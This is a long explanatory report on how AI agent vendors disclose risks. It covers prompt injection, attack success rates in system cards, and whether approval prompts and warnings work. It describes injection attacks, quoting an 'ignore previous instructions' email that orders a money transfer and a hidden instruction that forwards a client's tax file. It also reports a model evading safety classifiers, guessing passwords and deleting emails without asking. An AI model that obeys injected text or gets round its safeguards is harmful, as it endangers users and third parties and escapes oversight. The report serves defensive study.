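# Risk disclosures by AI agent vendors: what they accomplish and whom they protect

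## What agent vendors disclose, where, and to whom

An AI agent is a product built on an AI model that takes actions, such as browsing, sending messages, editing files or making payments, with limited human involvement. Its vendor is the company that offers it, whether or not that company built the underlying model. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft are all vendors that publish risk disclosures, which are statements about what their agents may do wrong and how outsiders may attack them. These disclosures may reach the user, who gives the agent its tasks, or the deployer, an organisation that uses a vendor's agent to serve its staff or customers. They much more rarely reach third parties, meaning anyone else the agent's actions affect.

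When a chatbot makes a mistake, a person still has to act on the bad answer before anything happens, but an agent can act on its own. Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork safely*, the support page for an agent that works in a user's files, browser and apps, divides the agent's tools into read tools (opening an inbox, taking a screenshot) and write tools (deleting a file, running a command, clicking on the screen), and describes the write tools as riskier. Agents can cause harm even without an attacker, and OpenAI's *Safety in building agents*, a guide for developers, gives the examples of an agent that offers a refund it should not offer and a model that passes more private data to a connected tool than the user expected. Newer products also run with less supervision. The "dots" in OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) are always-on agents, each with its own computer,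 that work across whatever apps the user connects.

The attack that vendors discuss most is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in content an agent reads so that the agent follows them instead of its user's. In Anthropic's example, a user asks its model, Claude, to summarise some emails, one of which contains an attacker's instructions to ignore previous instructions and transfer $1,000 to a certain account. The model receives the user's request and the attacker's email as text in the same input, and it has no fully reliable way to tell commands from content it should only read. If it treats the attacker's text as a command and has a tool that moves money, it will make the transfer.

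According to Anthropic, a prompt injection attack can succeed only if two conditions hold at once: the agent can read content from outside the sources the user trusts, and it can take actions that could harm the user. An agent that sorts email usually meets both conditions, the first because anyone can write to a mailbox. Crude "ignore your instructions" attacks are becoming less typical. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, with the kind of plausible pretext a con artist would use on a person.

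### The accountant's mailbox

Suppose an accountant asks a browser agent to sort a mailbox. One email contains an instruction, invisible to human readers, to find one client's tax file and forward it to an outside address. The agent forwards the file, which holds the client's name, tax number and bank details. A fraudster uses them, and the client loses $18,000.

The accountant is the user. If an accounting firm supplied the agent to its staff, the firm is the deployer. The client is a third party who never opened the agent or saw a warning.

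The case is hypothetical, but a vendor has described the attack in it. *OpenAI Hardens ChatGPT Atlas Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2025) quotes OpenAI on a malicious email that tries to make an agent forward "sensitive tax documents" to the attacker's address. The client's position is also plausible. When OpenAI launched an agent that could look through a user's calendar and email, Privacy International's *Do early steps into agentic AI respect our needs for privacy* asked what would happen to the data of the user's family and employer.

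### Five places where vendors state risks

The accountant could have seen a warning on a support page or consent screen, or in the terms of service, a system card or a securities filing. These have different authors and readers, and very different legal weight.

Product and support staff usually write the support pages. Most are for ordinary users, but vendors also keep separate pages for developers and for deployers' system administrators. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Workspace Agents for Enterprise and Business*, for instance, recommends that organisations limit each agent to the access it needs. People can run an agent without opening a support page, and the page is not a contract by itself, although a vendor's terms may refer to it. It still has legal consequences. US consumer-protection law forbids deceptive statements to consumers wherever a company makes them, and in a product-liability suit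 the page may count as the product's warning. A person who sues for failure to warn claims that a product was defective because it lacked reasonable instructions or warnings, and the vendor's natural reply is to cite the page. A design-defect claim instead alleges that the vendor did not use a reasonable safer design.

Consent screens are shorter, often a sentence or two that a product team places where the user makes a decision. When someone switches on the agent features in Windows 11, a pop-up warns that the features "may impact the performance or security of your device", according to Windows Report's *Microsoft Confirms Windows 11 Agentic Features Comes With Security Risks*. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* explains that an approval card describes the app and the proposed action, and that the user can decline it, allow it once or, in some cases, allow later actions too.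 The broadest setting, "Allow all actions", is described as carrying "elevated risk". OpenAI had announced an "Elevated Risk" label for such features in February 2026, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Introduces New Safeguards in ChatGPT to Prevent AI Prompt Injection* (2026). Only the person using the agent sees these screens. A click can form a contract if the screen gives fair notice of the terms, but a click on "Allow" for a single email is more like a record that the vendor can use later to show that the user approved that action.

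The terms of service are a contract, written by lawyers, between the vendor and the user or deployer, who accepts them when opening an account. Consumer law overrides some clauses in some places. Vendors use the terms to cap their liability, limiting how much they must pay whatever the loss. The agreement may be spread over several documents. In *Using ChatGPT agent in line with our policies* (2025), OpenAI reminds people that all users of the agent have agreed to its Usage Policies, Service Terms and Terms of Use. The accountant's client agreed to none of them, and a contract does not ordinarily bind someone who never entered it.

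A system card is a document published with a model or product that reports its safety tests, known risks and safeguards. The vendor's own safety researchers write it, mostly for other researchers, journalists and the security staff of large customers. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent System Card*, dated 17 July 2025, names broader user reach and access to a command terminal as new risks. OpenAI also explains there why it chose, as a precaution, to treat the launch as "High capability" in biology and chemistry. This information is of little use to an accountant. The attack success rates that such cards may contain are more relevant. They give the share of attack attempts in a test that made the agent do what the attacker wanted. System cards began as voluntary documents. Since January 2026 a California statute, SB 53, has required developers of the largest models to publish a report with each new model,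 and a system card can serve as that report. The requirement applies to models, so an agent product built on an existing model does not trigger it.

Companies that sell shares or bonds to the public make securities filings, which lawyers and finance staff draft for investors. A risk factor in a filing describes something that could make the investment lose value, which may include an agent leaking customer data. US securities law requires companies to disclose material risks, and investors can sue if a company describes those risks misleadingly. Microsoft files every year, and Anthropic filed a prospectus in 2026.

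The accountant is most likely to notice a single sentence in a pop-up and least likely to read the document subject to the strictest rules.

### The wording at Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI

The support pages contain three kinds of statement. Some make factual claims about the product, which can be judged by whether they are true. Some give advice, which can be judged by whether anyone could follow it and still use the product. A few assign responsibility for what the agent does, and their legal effect depends on contract and liability law.

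Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025) consists almost entirely of facts about a Windows setting that gives agents their own accounts and a separate desktop to work in. The setting is off by default, and only an administrator can turn it on, which enables it for everyone who uses the device. Agents can then request access to six folders, including Documents, Downloads and Desktop. The main danger, which Microsoft calls cross-prompt injection, is that malicious content in a document or an on-screen element can override an agent's instructions, with results such as "data exfiltration or malware installation". The only advice on whether to turn the setting on is a one-sentence recommendation to read the information and understand the security implications. Microsoft does not address who bears any losses.

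Because of the administrator rule, the administrator of a shared office computer sees the warning pop-up and makes the choice, while colleagues find the feature already on. Microsoft has since narrowed this gap. In later preview builds, Windows prompts for consent when an agent requests files in the six folders, and the user can choose to allow access always, be asked every time, or never allow it. The "Allow Always" option is somewhat at odds with Microsoft's stated goal, on the same page, that users approve all queries for their data.

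Anthropic gives far more advice, on two pages that covered Cowork and the browser extension Claude in Chrome as of late November 2026. In *Use Claude in Chrome safely*, Anthropic warns that "The risk is not zero" and reports an attack success rate of under 0.08% in its internal testing of one model, Claude Opus 4.8. On the same page, it "strongly" advises against using the extension to act on sensitive information, including financial accounts, legal documents, medical information, work accounts with sensitive company data, and sites that hold other people's personal information. For Cowork, it advises users to keep financial documents out of the agent's reach and to watch for suspicious actions.

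An accountant's mailbox falls under several of the headings on that list, so an accountant who followed it strictly could give the agent very little work. Yet Anthropic sells the extension on Team and Enterprise plans, and it recommends that organisations with sensitive data use an allowlist, which restricts the agent to sites the administrator has approved. The two pieces of advice are hard to reconcile, because the first seems to rule out sensitive work accounts and the second seems to allow them with careful configuration.

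Anthropic concedes that the advice to keep watch has limits. It tells Cowork users not to expect to check every command, and warns that an agent working without pausing for approval could act on an injected instruction before they notice. Scheduled tasks run even when the user's computer is off, so nobody can monitor them in real time.

Anthropic nevertheless lists those scheduled tasks among the things for which the user is responsible. "You remain responsible for all actions taken by Claude performed on your behalf", it writes on the Cowork page, and the Chrome page has nearly the same sentence. The lists that follow include messages sent, purchases, and data accessed or modified. The sentence may not cover what happened to the accountant. Anthropic describes a successful injection as one in which Claude carries out the attacker's instructions rather than the user's. By that description,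 the agent forwarded the tax file on the attacker's behalf, so the sentence arguably doesn't apply. Anthropic could answer that the accountant started the task and granted the access, and the support page doesn't settle the question.

OpenAI has carried its warning over from one agent product to its successor. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* now opens by saying that the agent, launched in July 2025, is no longer available, and refers readers to ChatGPT Work. Further down, it still lists the plans on which agent mode is "currently available" and warns that the safeguards "don't eliminate all risks" and that users should monitor the agent and take care. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* covers the successor's browser. A copy from 28 November 2026 lists prompt injection, phishing and unintended actions as risks OpenAI tests for, and adds: "Those safeguards do not eliminate every risk, so review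 sensitive steps and important results."

Much of the rest of the page describes controls. ChatGPT asks before it visits a new website, unless the user changes the setting, and OpenAI marks the "Always allow" option as not recommended. ChatGPT is also designed to ask before actions that are hard to reverse or that create a financial or legal commitment. For connected apps, OpenAI lists sending an email among the actions that can require additional review. In the accountant's case, an approval card might well have appeared before the file was sent, and the outcome would have depended on whether the accountant read it. The page has no counterpart to Anthropic's sentence about responsibility, so users have to read the terms to find out who is responsible for what the agent does. OpenAI is also much more welcoming towards financial work than Anthropic, and one of its sample tasks is reconciling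 invoices and updating records in accounting software.

These quotations are accurate only as of their dates, because vendors edit the pages without announcing what changed. In November 2025 Microsoft gave stronger advice, which Windows Central's *Microsoft has issued an urgent warning to Windows 11 users* quoted as "only enable this feature if you understand the security implications". A tutorial on a Windows forum, *Enable or Disable Experimental Agentic Features in Windows 11*, has the same wording. By June 2026 the milder recommendation had replaced it. Microsoft's editor's note lists updates of 17 November and 5 December 2025 and gives a reason for each, but does not mention this change. The December update also added support for agent connectors, and the page now describes folder-by-folder consent. Microsoft may have thought this stronger control justified the softer wording.

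OpenAI's page changed more in substance. In July 2026, the cloud browser worked only on public websites. On 25 August, it gained the ability to sign in to accounts, which Notebookcheck noted OpenAI's documentation had ruled out shortly before. A user who read the page in July and was still using the product in September was relying on a description of a safer tool. OpenAI labels the page "Updated: last month" but provides no edit history, and Anthropic's two pages are undated. If the accountant's client sued, the lawyers would first have to establish which wording was online on the day the agent forwarded the file.

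### Four effects a warning could have

A disclosure might have changed the outcome for the client by informing the user or by deterring deployment. If the accountant had read that a hidden line in an email can redirect the agent, they might have kept client mail away from it or checked every message before the agent sent it. An administrator who read Microsoft's page might have left the setting off, or the firm might have decided against using the agent because its vendor warns against using it on sensitive work accounts.

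It could also shape regulation, which would come too late to help this client but might help later ones. Officials notice these statements. At the launch of ChatGPT agent, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, warned that it might disclose private data. The OECD's incident monitor recorded his warning as an "AI hazard", its category for a credible risk that has not yet caused harm (*OpenAI CEO Warns of ChatGPT Agent Data Disclosure Risks*, 2025).

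The disclosure may instead do nothing to prevent the fraud and only shift liability for the $18,000. If it makes the user responsible and a contract backs it up, the accountant is more likely to bear the loss, or the client if the accountant cannot pay. But a vendor that has publicly described a malicious email making an agent forward tax documents will find it hard to argue that such an attack was unforeseeable, which makes the vendor more likely to bear the loss.

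## What system cards reveal about an agent's risk, and what they omit

A support page can warn users that an attack might succeed. To gauge the size of that risk, they can look to a system card, where the vendor reports how often attacks succeeded in testing. But few agents have their own card, and the figures in existing cards are hard to convert into a meaningful probability for an individual user.

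### From model cards to agent cards

In a paper first circulated in 2018, Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed that developers publish a short "model card" with each trained model, stating its intended uses and how well it performed for different groups of people. Their examples were small, single-purpose models, including one that detected smiles in photographs. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) lists a dozen similar schemes that followed, including datasheets, audit cards and a 2022 proposal for "system cards" for AI used in public policy.

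OpenAI called its March 2023 report on GPT-4 a "system card." Despite the name, these cards have mostly covered models rather than everything the user deals with. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model Claude Opus 5 has more than 190 pages, seven of which concern prompt injection. After its GPT-4 card, OpenAI also published cards for agent products, including one in January 2025 for Operator, an agent with its own web browser, and another six months later for ChatGPT agent.

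### Why a card for the model does not describe the product

An agent vendor adds tools, memory, permissions and safeguards to a model, and all of these affect what the hidden instruction in the accountant's mailbox can do. If the agent has no tool for sending anything, it can't send the tax file even if the model obeys the instruction. If the agent keeps a memory between tasks, an instruction it reads on Monday may still influence it on Thursday. Permissions determine whether the agent stops for approval before it sends the file. A safeguard outside the model may flag the instruction before the model reads it, or block the outgoing email. A test of the model alone covers none of this, which is why Staufer and colleagues warn that regulators and buyers who rely on model-only documents risk "false assurance".

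The Opus 5 card includes an unusually direct measurement of how much added safeguards matter. For its browser test, Anthropic prepared 129 environments containing attacks by professional red-teamers, people who attack a system to find its weaknesses, and ran several models through them in the software of its Cowork product. With extended thinking on and no safeguards, 29.7% of attack attempts succeeded against Claude Mythos 5 and 3.70% against Opus 5. No attack succeeded against either model once Anthropic switched on auto mode, which combines "probes" that scan incoming content for injected instructions with a classifier that checks the agent's actions before they run. The figures without safeguards make Mythos 5 look eight times as risky as Opus 5, but the test found no difference between them with auto mode on.

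A reader can also make the opposite mistake and credit an agent with safeguards it lacks. VentureBeat, which compared four developers' disclosures in June 2026, points out that a company building its own agent on Anthropic's API, the interface through which outside software uses a model, gets the model without the product safeguards. That company cannot rely on the figure for Cowork. Cowork always runs the probes, but people who use it without auto mode can't rely on the figure either, because Anthropic left that configuration out of the browser test.

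Sometimes two products use the same model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same model, and that Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards so that everyone can use it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the previous version, 5.1, covers both products.

A model's card can still contain information useful to a deployer that no support page mentions. When Anthropic monitored its staff's use of Opus 5, it caught the model trying to get round safety classifiers or network restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it checked. During one evaluation, an early version was accidentally logged out of a service and tried to get back in by guessing common passwords. No attacker was involved in these cases, and a firm deciding whether to leave its credentials within an agent's reach would want to know about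 them. However, Anthropic also states that the card's alignment testing, which looks for this sort of misbehaviour, largely covers the model and not products such as Cowork.

### The 2025 AI Agent Index

The best evidence on how many agents have their own safety documents comes from the AI Agent Index, by researchers at Cambridge, MIT and several other institutions. Staufer and colleagues selected 30 agents from 95 candidates. To qualify, an agent had to work with limited supervision, be open to the public, handle general-purpose tasks and need no programming to set up. It also needed a large audience or a developer that was either worth at least $1 billion or had joined one of several industry groups or safety commitments. The final list includes ChatGPT agent, Claude Code, web browsers such as Perplexity's Comet, and business platforms such as HubSpot's Breeze.

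Seven authors then filled in 45 fields for each agent, 1,350 in all, and a second annotator checked every entry. They used public documents, demos and correspondence with developers, and did not test the agents. AI Agent Index's *Further Details* adds that companies had four weeks to correct their entries. Only 23% responded, and the project received substantive comments on four of the 30 agents.

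Four of the 30 agents had their own system cards: ChatGPT agent, OpenAI's Codex, Claude Code and Google's Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. The annotators found no internal safety results for 25 agents and no information about third-party testing for 23. Staufer and colleagues are not quite consistent about the number of cards, because one of their case studies describes ChatGPT agent as one of only two systems with a "dedicated" card. Presumably, two of the four are less clear-cut cases.

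Published counts of empty fields also differ. The University of Cambridge's press release of 20 February 2026, *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, gives 198. The paper and the AI Agent Index website both give 227, about 17% of the total, so that is the current figure. Other counts changed too, including the number of agents with known security incidents or concerns, which is five in the press release and eight in the paper.

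The gaps are much worse in the Index's safety section, where 135 of 240 fields were empty. Claude Code was the only agent with an entry in all eight safety fields, while Manus and Moonshot AI's agent had one each. Comet, which Staufer and colleagues place at the highest level of autonomy in the Index, had no published safety evaluation of its own, even though security researchers had found several ways in 2025 to inject instructions into it.

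The authors describe the pattern as a weaker form of "safety-washing", in which developers publish reassuring frameworks and report what their agents can do, but withhold the evidence needed to judge the risk. Developers refer to a framework for 15 of the 30 agents but disclose internal safety results for only five. They report capability benchmarks for only nine, so the contrast between capability and safety reporting is less stark than the authors suggest. Many of these developers publish few measurements of any kind.

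An empty field means only that the annotators found nothing public. A vendor may have run tests without publishing the results. Some vendors also cannot test everything. HubSpot's Breeze runs on OpenAI's models, and HubSpot's customers decide what their agents do, so HubSpot cannot fully inspect the model or foresee every use. These limits are a fair reason for not publishing a single risk figure, but a weaker one for saying so little about tests already done. An outside firm has done penetration testing on Breeze, and HubSpot has published neither the method nor the results.

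### What the large developers have published since

The Index stops at 31 December 2025. Large developers have published a good deal since then, mostly in cards for models, but the developers do not all measure the same things. VentureBeat found that Anthropic's May 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.8 gave prompt injection results for four settings in which an agent works, namely tool use, coding, computer use and browsing. OpenAI's April card for GPT-5.5 covered only connectors to other apps, and tested only attacks that OpenAI already knew about. Google described Gemini 3 as more resistant to prompt injection but did not give a rate of successful attacks. Meta tested its separate guardrail software on a public benchmark, where it cut successful attacks from 17.6% to 1.75%.

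OpenAI's earlier card for GPT-5.2 named two prompt injection benchmarks, but VentureBeat noted that the card did not give rates for each surface or show how those rates changed when an attacker kept trying.

The GPT-5.5 result is easy to misread. OpenAI reports a robustness score, where higher is better, of 0.963, down from 0.998 for an earlier model. If the score is the share of attacks that failed, then 3.7% succeeded, which matches the 3.70% in Anthropic's browser test of Opus 5. But the two figures are hardly comparable, because OpenAI tested known attacks on connectors, while Anthropic tested red-teamers' attacks on a browser agent without its safeguards.

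Anthropic's Opus 5 card includes one comparison across vendors. It uses a benchmark that the security firm Gray Swan built with the UK and US governments' AI testing bodies and several model developers. The benchmark has 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks, chosen because they worked on more than one model. Given 15 attempts, an attacker succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5 and 20.0% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic has an interest in that result, but the set-up does not appear to favour it, because Anthropic ran its own models without extra safeguards, while the competitors' public versions may have included some.

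Later cards continue the practice. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a review of Anthropic's November card, lists a section on prompt injection in agentic systems. Cards for agent products can also go out of date when the vendor withdraws the product. One of the four agent cards in the Index describes ChatGPT agent, which OpenAI has withdrawn.

### One attack success rate, followed for a year

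Anthropic has published attack success rates for its browser extension since the first pilot, so readers can track them over time. *Piloting Claude in Chrome* (August 2025) reported on 123 test cases covering 29 attack scenarios. Without mitigations, 23.6% of attacks succeeded. In one successful attack, the attacker claimed in an email that the security team wanted messages deleted, and the agent deleted the user's emails without asking. New mitigations cut the rate to 11.2%. These tests used an experimental autonomous mode, in which the agent asked for approval less often than usual. On a separate set of four browser-specific attack types, the mitigations cut the rate from 35.7% to zero.

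The programmer Willison (2025) called 11.2% "still a catastrophic failure rate" and doubted that such a product should be released without fully reliable protection. Anthropic did not dispute that the rate was too high. It limited the pilot to 1,000 users and said it wanted the percentages much closer to zero before a wider release.

By November 2025, Anthropic was using a different test, in which an automated attacker combined techniques known to work and had 100 attempts in each environment, adapting as it went. Against Claude Opus 4.5, 8.0% of attacks succeeded without safeguards and 1.4% with the newest ones. Anthropic wrote that even 1% "still represents meaningful risk".

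The figures published at general release, in August 2026, come from another test. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* reports that no attack in the company's original evaluation still succeeded against its newest models, even without the probes and classifiers, so Anthropic replaced that evaluation with stronger attacks from professional red-teamers. Without safeguards, the new attacks succeeded 17.6% of the time against Opus 4.5 and 3.8% against Opus 5. With the probes and the classifier running, none succeeded against Opus 5 and 0.3% succeeded against Claude Fable 5. Anthropic checked the successful attacks by hand and found that all were in low-severity scenarios.

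The 11.2% and 0.3% rates are not safe to compare because they have different denominators. Neither is a rate per user, task or hour of browsing. The August 2025 rate covered test cases in which somebody deliberately attacked the agent. The 2026 rate covered only attacks that reached the model, leaving out cases where the agent's route through a task never brought it to the malicious text. Leaving those cases out gives a higher rate than counting every attack the testers planted. The attacks, the models and the grading system had also changed.

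Anthropic ran Opus 4.5 on both tests, which gives some idea of how much the choice of test matters. With the strongest safeguards available in November 2025, the model had a rate of 1.4% on that month's test and 16.7% on the 2026 test, about twelve times as high. Anthropic had switched on extended thinking for the second test and changed the grading, so the attacks may not account for the whole difference. In Anthropic's July card, extended thinking raised the rate for Opus 4.8 in the browser test from 17.8% to 31.5%. Even so, the 1.4% that users saw in November 2025 measured performance against only one set of attacks, and a stronger set was possible.

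On the new test alone, which gives the fairest comparison, the attack success rate fell from 16.7% with the safeguards of November 2025 to zero for Opus 5 with current ones. Users may not be safer, though, because the product also changed. More people can use the extension since Anthropic opened it to every paid plan in December 2025. Users also check less of what the agent does by default. According to Anthropic, at general release the agent began approving actions it judged safe without asking the user, unless the user turned this off.

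### From a published rate to one user's risk

Even a low success rate per attempt can give an attacker a substantial chance of succeeding if they can keep trying. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1−(1−p)^n. At the pilot's 11.2%, ten attempts give an attacker about a 70% chance. At the 0.3% for Fable 5, a hundred attempts give about a 26% chance.

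But the published data show that the attempts are not independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports results from an earlier Gray Swan benchmark at one, ten and 100 attempts. The Opus 5 card has similar pairs of figures. The table compares the formula's results with the testers' findings.

| Test and model | Success per attempt | Attempts | Formula | Observed |
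|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier Gray Swan benchmark, Opus 4.5 (The Decoder) | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Earlier Gray Swan benchmark, Opus 4.5 (The Decoder) | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Newer Gray Swan benchmark, GPT-5.6 Sol (Anthropic) | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Browser test, Opus 4.8 with thinking (Anthropic) | 31.5% | 10 | 98% | 63% |
| Browser test, Opus 5 with thinking (Anthropic) | 3.70% | 10 | 31% | 8.5% |

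The formula's estimate is too high every time, and nearly four times too high for Opus 5, because the successes are concentrated in a few scenarios. A rate of 3.70% over 1,290 attempts is about 48 successes, and they all fell in 11 of the 129 scenarios. A simple model comes close to this result. If attempts succeed 37% of the time in one scenario in ten and never in the rest, the average success rate is 3.7%, but ten attempts per scenario will produce at least one success in only about 10% of scenarios.

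That is good news for most users, but if the accountant's mailbox resembles one of the weak cases, an attacker with ten attempts is almost certain to get through. Anthropic notes that a single piece of malicious text on a public page can compromise any agent that processes it. An attacker can therefore reuse a working attack, and losses across users may come together rather than evenly over time.

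A test with no successful attacks can also mislead, because the true rate may still be above zero. If the true rate were 0.23%, 1,290 independent attempts would still produce no successes about one time in twenty. Because attempts within a scenario are so closely related, it is safer to count the 129 scenarios, in which case a test with no successes is compatible with up to about 2.3% of similar scenarios being vulnerable. Anthropic's support page for Chrome gives a seemingly precise attack success rate of under 0.08% for Opus 4.8. That figure is consistent with a single success in 1,290 attempts, which would also match the line in the July card that records one broken scenario out of 129.

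The accountant would still need two numbers that these cards do not supply. One is how often the agent will encounter hostile content. Suppose it reads 20,000 emails a year and each attack that reaches it has a 0.3% chance of success. If one email in 10,000 contains an attack, the agent encounters two a year, and the chance that at least one succeeds is about 0.6%. If one in 100 does, it encounters 200, and the chance rises to about 45%. Both frequencies are invented, and the cards do not indicate which is more realistic.

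System cards also omit the size of the loss from a successful attack. In a test, one attack might make the agent archive a newsletter and another might make it send a tax file to an outsider, but the success rate counts both equally. Anthropic's remark that the successful attacks on Fable 5 were of low severity helps a little, but it doesn't include what the agent did or how much similar actions would harm an accountant's client.

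The test attacks may also differ from real ones. Anthropic argues that some of its tests deliberately favor the attacker, who can refine an attack against the exact scenario and try many times. Real attackers usually don't know the target's set-up, and repeated attempts increase their risk of detection. This is a reasonable argument that the rates overstate everyday risk. But tests can only include attacks that somebody has already found, and Anthropic acknowledges that a model that does well against established attacks can still fall to a new one.

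### What a usable agent card would state

Researchers have made a start on a format. Staufer and colleagues call their own 45-field entries "agent cards", and say that no comparable framework exists for documenting agents. They want developers to publish agent-specific system cards, and want evaluations to cover the tools an agent actually uses. VentureBeat approaches the problem from the buyer's side, with questions for a company to put to vendors before it signs. Combining their proposals with what the calculations above lacked, a card that an accounting firm could use would state:

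- which product, version and default settings the vendor tested, and when, with a new edition whenever the tools or safeguards change
- what the agent can read and do, what it remembers between tasks, when it asks for approval, how the vendor isolates it from the rest of the computer, and how it behaves on other people's websites (the Index's authors single out the last two as gaps)
- attack success rates for each surface, with and without safeguards, and which of those figures applies to a customer who builds on the API
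- how the attacker worked, including whether it adapted to the agent's responses, and whether anyone outside the company took part
- results per attempt and per scenario, with the number of attempts, as Anthropic already gives for coding, computer use and browsing
- what the agent did in the successful attacks, sorted by the harm that would have followed
- how often the agent meets suspected attacks in real use, and what incidents have occurred

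Outsiders could fill in some of this from public documents, as the Index does, but only the vendor can supply the frequency of attacks. Anthropic evidently has some of the data, since it says it draws on real-world monitoring when it collects attacks for training. A published frequency would be imperfect, because a monitor counts only the attacks it recognises, and an accountant's mailbox may attract more attacks than the average user's. But even a rough range would narrow the gap between 0.6% and 45%.

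Vendors reasonably object that such a card would be expensive for a small company, would go out of date quickly, and could help attackers if it described successful attacks in too much detail. A harder problem is that disclosing risks candidly makes a vendor look bad. VentureBeat observed that Anthropic's 31.5% for Opus 4.8 looked like a liability beside competitors who had published nothing comparable, although it was the most informative figure in the comparison. The vendor with the easiest test can publish the most reassuring card as long as each vendor designs its own.

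A common external benchmark would reduce that temptation, but someone would have to keep making it harder. Anthropic has already stopped reporting one of Gray Swan's benchmarks because its models had scored at or near the maximum for several releases, and it could no longer use the results to tell them apart.

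## Whether warnings change how people and organisations use agents

Even a complete agent card would help the accountant's client only if it changed what somebody did. Before a warning can prevent harm, the user has to see it, read it, understand it, believe it, and then follow it, which must take no more effort or money than they are willing to spend. If nine in ten of the users who reached each step got through it, about 59% would get through all five. If eight in ten did, about 33% would.

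Those rates are invented, but researchers have measured some real ones, mostly for older kinds of warning and recently for agents. The rates depend a lot on whether the warning interrupts users or they have to look for it.

### Warnings that users have to look for

*Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* (Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen, 2014) tracked 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 online software companies and found that only one or two in every thousand shoppers opened the licence agreement. Most of those who did read no more than a small portion. According to *Boilerplate* (2019), a law review article on consumers' views of standard terms, 90% of people who open such terms online spend less than two minutes on them.

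*Does Contract Disclosure Matter?* (Marotta-Wurgler, 2012) examined the click records of software shoppers and found that making a licence more prominent had little effect on how many people read it. Reading the licence didn't seem to affect purchases either.

Users see the warnings in an agent's support page, terms of service and system card only if they go looking for them. Agent users have more reason to look than software shoppers, because an accountant connecting a mailbox has much more at stake than someone buying a photo editor, who can sensibly skip the licence. But even if agent users were fifty times as likely as those shoppers to open the page, only 5% to 10% would do so.

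### Warnings that interrupt

Browser security warnings fill the whole page, so users can hardly avoid seeing them. In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt (2013) studied how Firefox and Chrome users who had agreed to share their usage data responded to 25.4 million warnings. Some warnings concerned sites known to spread malicious software or to trick people into giving up passwords (phishing). Others were SSL warnings, which appear when the browser cannot verify a site's identity. The table shows the share of warnings that users clicked through to reach the site.

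| Type of warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| SSL | 33.0% | 70.2% |

Most people obeyed five of the six warnings, contrary to the common view among security experts that users ignore them all. People who share usage data may also care less about privacy and click through warnings more readily than others, in which case the true click-through rates are even lower.

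Part of the difference between the rows probably comes from how often each warning is correct. Nearly all the malware and phishing warnings were correct, but an SSL warning often means only that somebody configured a server badly. Accuracy does not explain why Chrome users clicked through SSL warnings twice as often as Firefox users. Bypassing an SSL warning took three clicks in Firefox and one in Chrome, but Akhawe and Felt doubt that this was the reason, since Chrome's malware warning took more clicks than Firefox's and people still bypassed it more often.

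They also point out that Firefox remembered a user's decision about a site by default, while Chrome showed the warning again on every visit. Someone who left one suspicious site but visited another nine times would have a click-through rate of 50% in Firefox and 90% in Chrome, despite behaving the same way in both. Some of the gap between the browsers may therefore come from how warnings were counted, and some may come from fatigue at seeing the same warning so often.

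Habituation, the weakening of a response to a repeated stimulus, is a popular explanation for ignored warnings, but the browser evidence for it is mixed. Malkin and Egelman (2018), in *An Experience Sampling Study of User Reactions to Browser Warnings*, surveyed more than 6,000 Chrome and Firefox users about real warnings they had just encountered. Users had many reasons for heeding or ignoring a warning, which varied with context, and no single failure, including habituation, dominated.

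Browser warnings may be too rare to lose their effect quickly. In Akhawe and Felt's data, copies of Chrome that showed any SSL warnings showed an average of fewer than four in about a month. An agent that asks permission for each action can easily show that many prompts in a few minutes.

### Approval prompts in Claude Code

Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, originally asked for approval by default before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives the figure as 97%. *The human in the loop illusion*, a Resilient Cyber newsletter article on the 93% figure, concludes that human approval was not working as a meaningful safety check.

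The approval rate alone is not enough to tell whether users review prompts carefully. If one prompt in 500 were for a dangerous command, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.8% of prompts, which is more than real users do. Judging how well users review prompts also requires knowing whether the few they reject are the dangerous ones.

To test this directly, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor and gave them coding work in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what for. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and nothing harmful ran if the tester approved it. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

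Anthropic tested auto mode, the automated check that replaces most approval prompts, on the same commands. Auto mode blocked 89% of them, and its performance did not decline as sessions got longer. The human testers caught only six of the 116 commands that auto mode let through, so human review would have added very little.

These results deserve scrutiny because they helped Anthropic justify making auto mode the default, which also lets customers run its agents for longer. The testers had little reason to protect a codebase that wasn't theirs. Akhawe and Felt describe an earlier laboratory study of browser warnings in which more than 40% of participants said the setting had influenced them to click through, either because they felt safe or because they wanted to finish the task. Programmers working on their own projects might well catch more than 13.6%. But the artificial setting does not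 easily explain why the testers' performance fell from 17% to 5%, because the setting stayed the same throughout.

Anthropic's evidence from real use is weaker. Among sessions its safety systems flagged, it found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and Anthropic recommends manual review for high-stakes changes. If users follow that advice, the manual sessions will involve riskier work to begin with.

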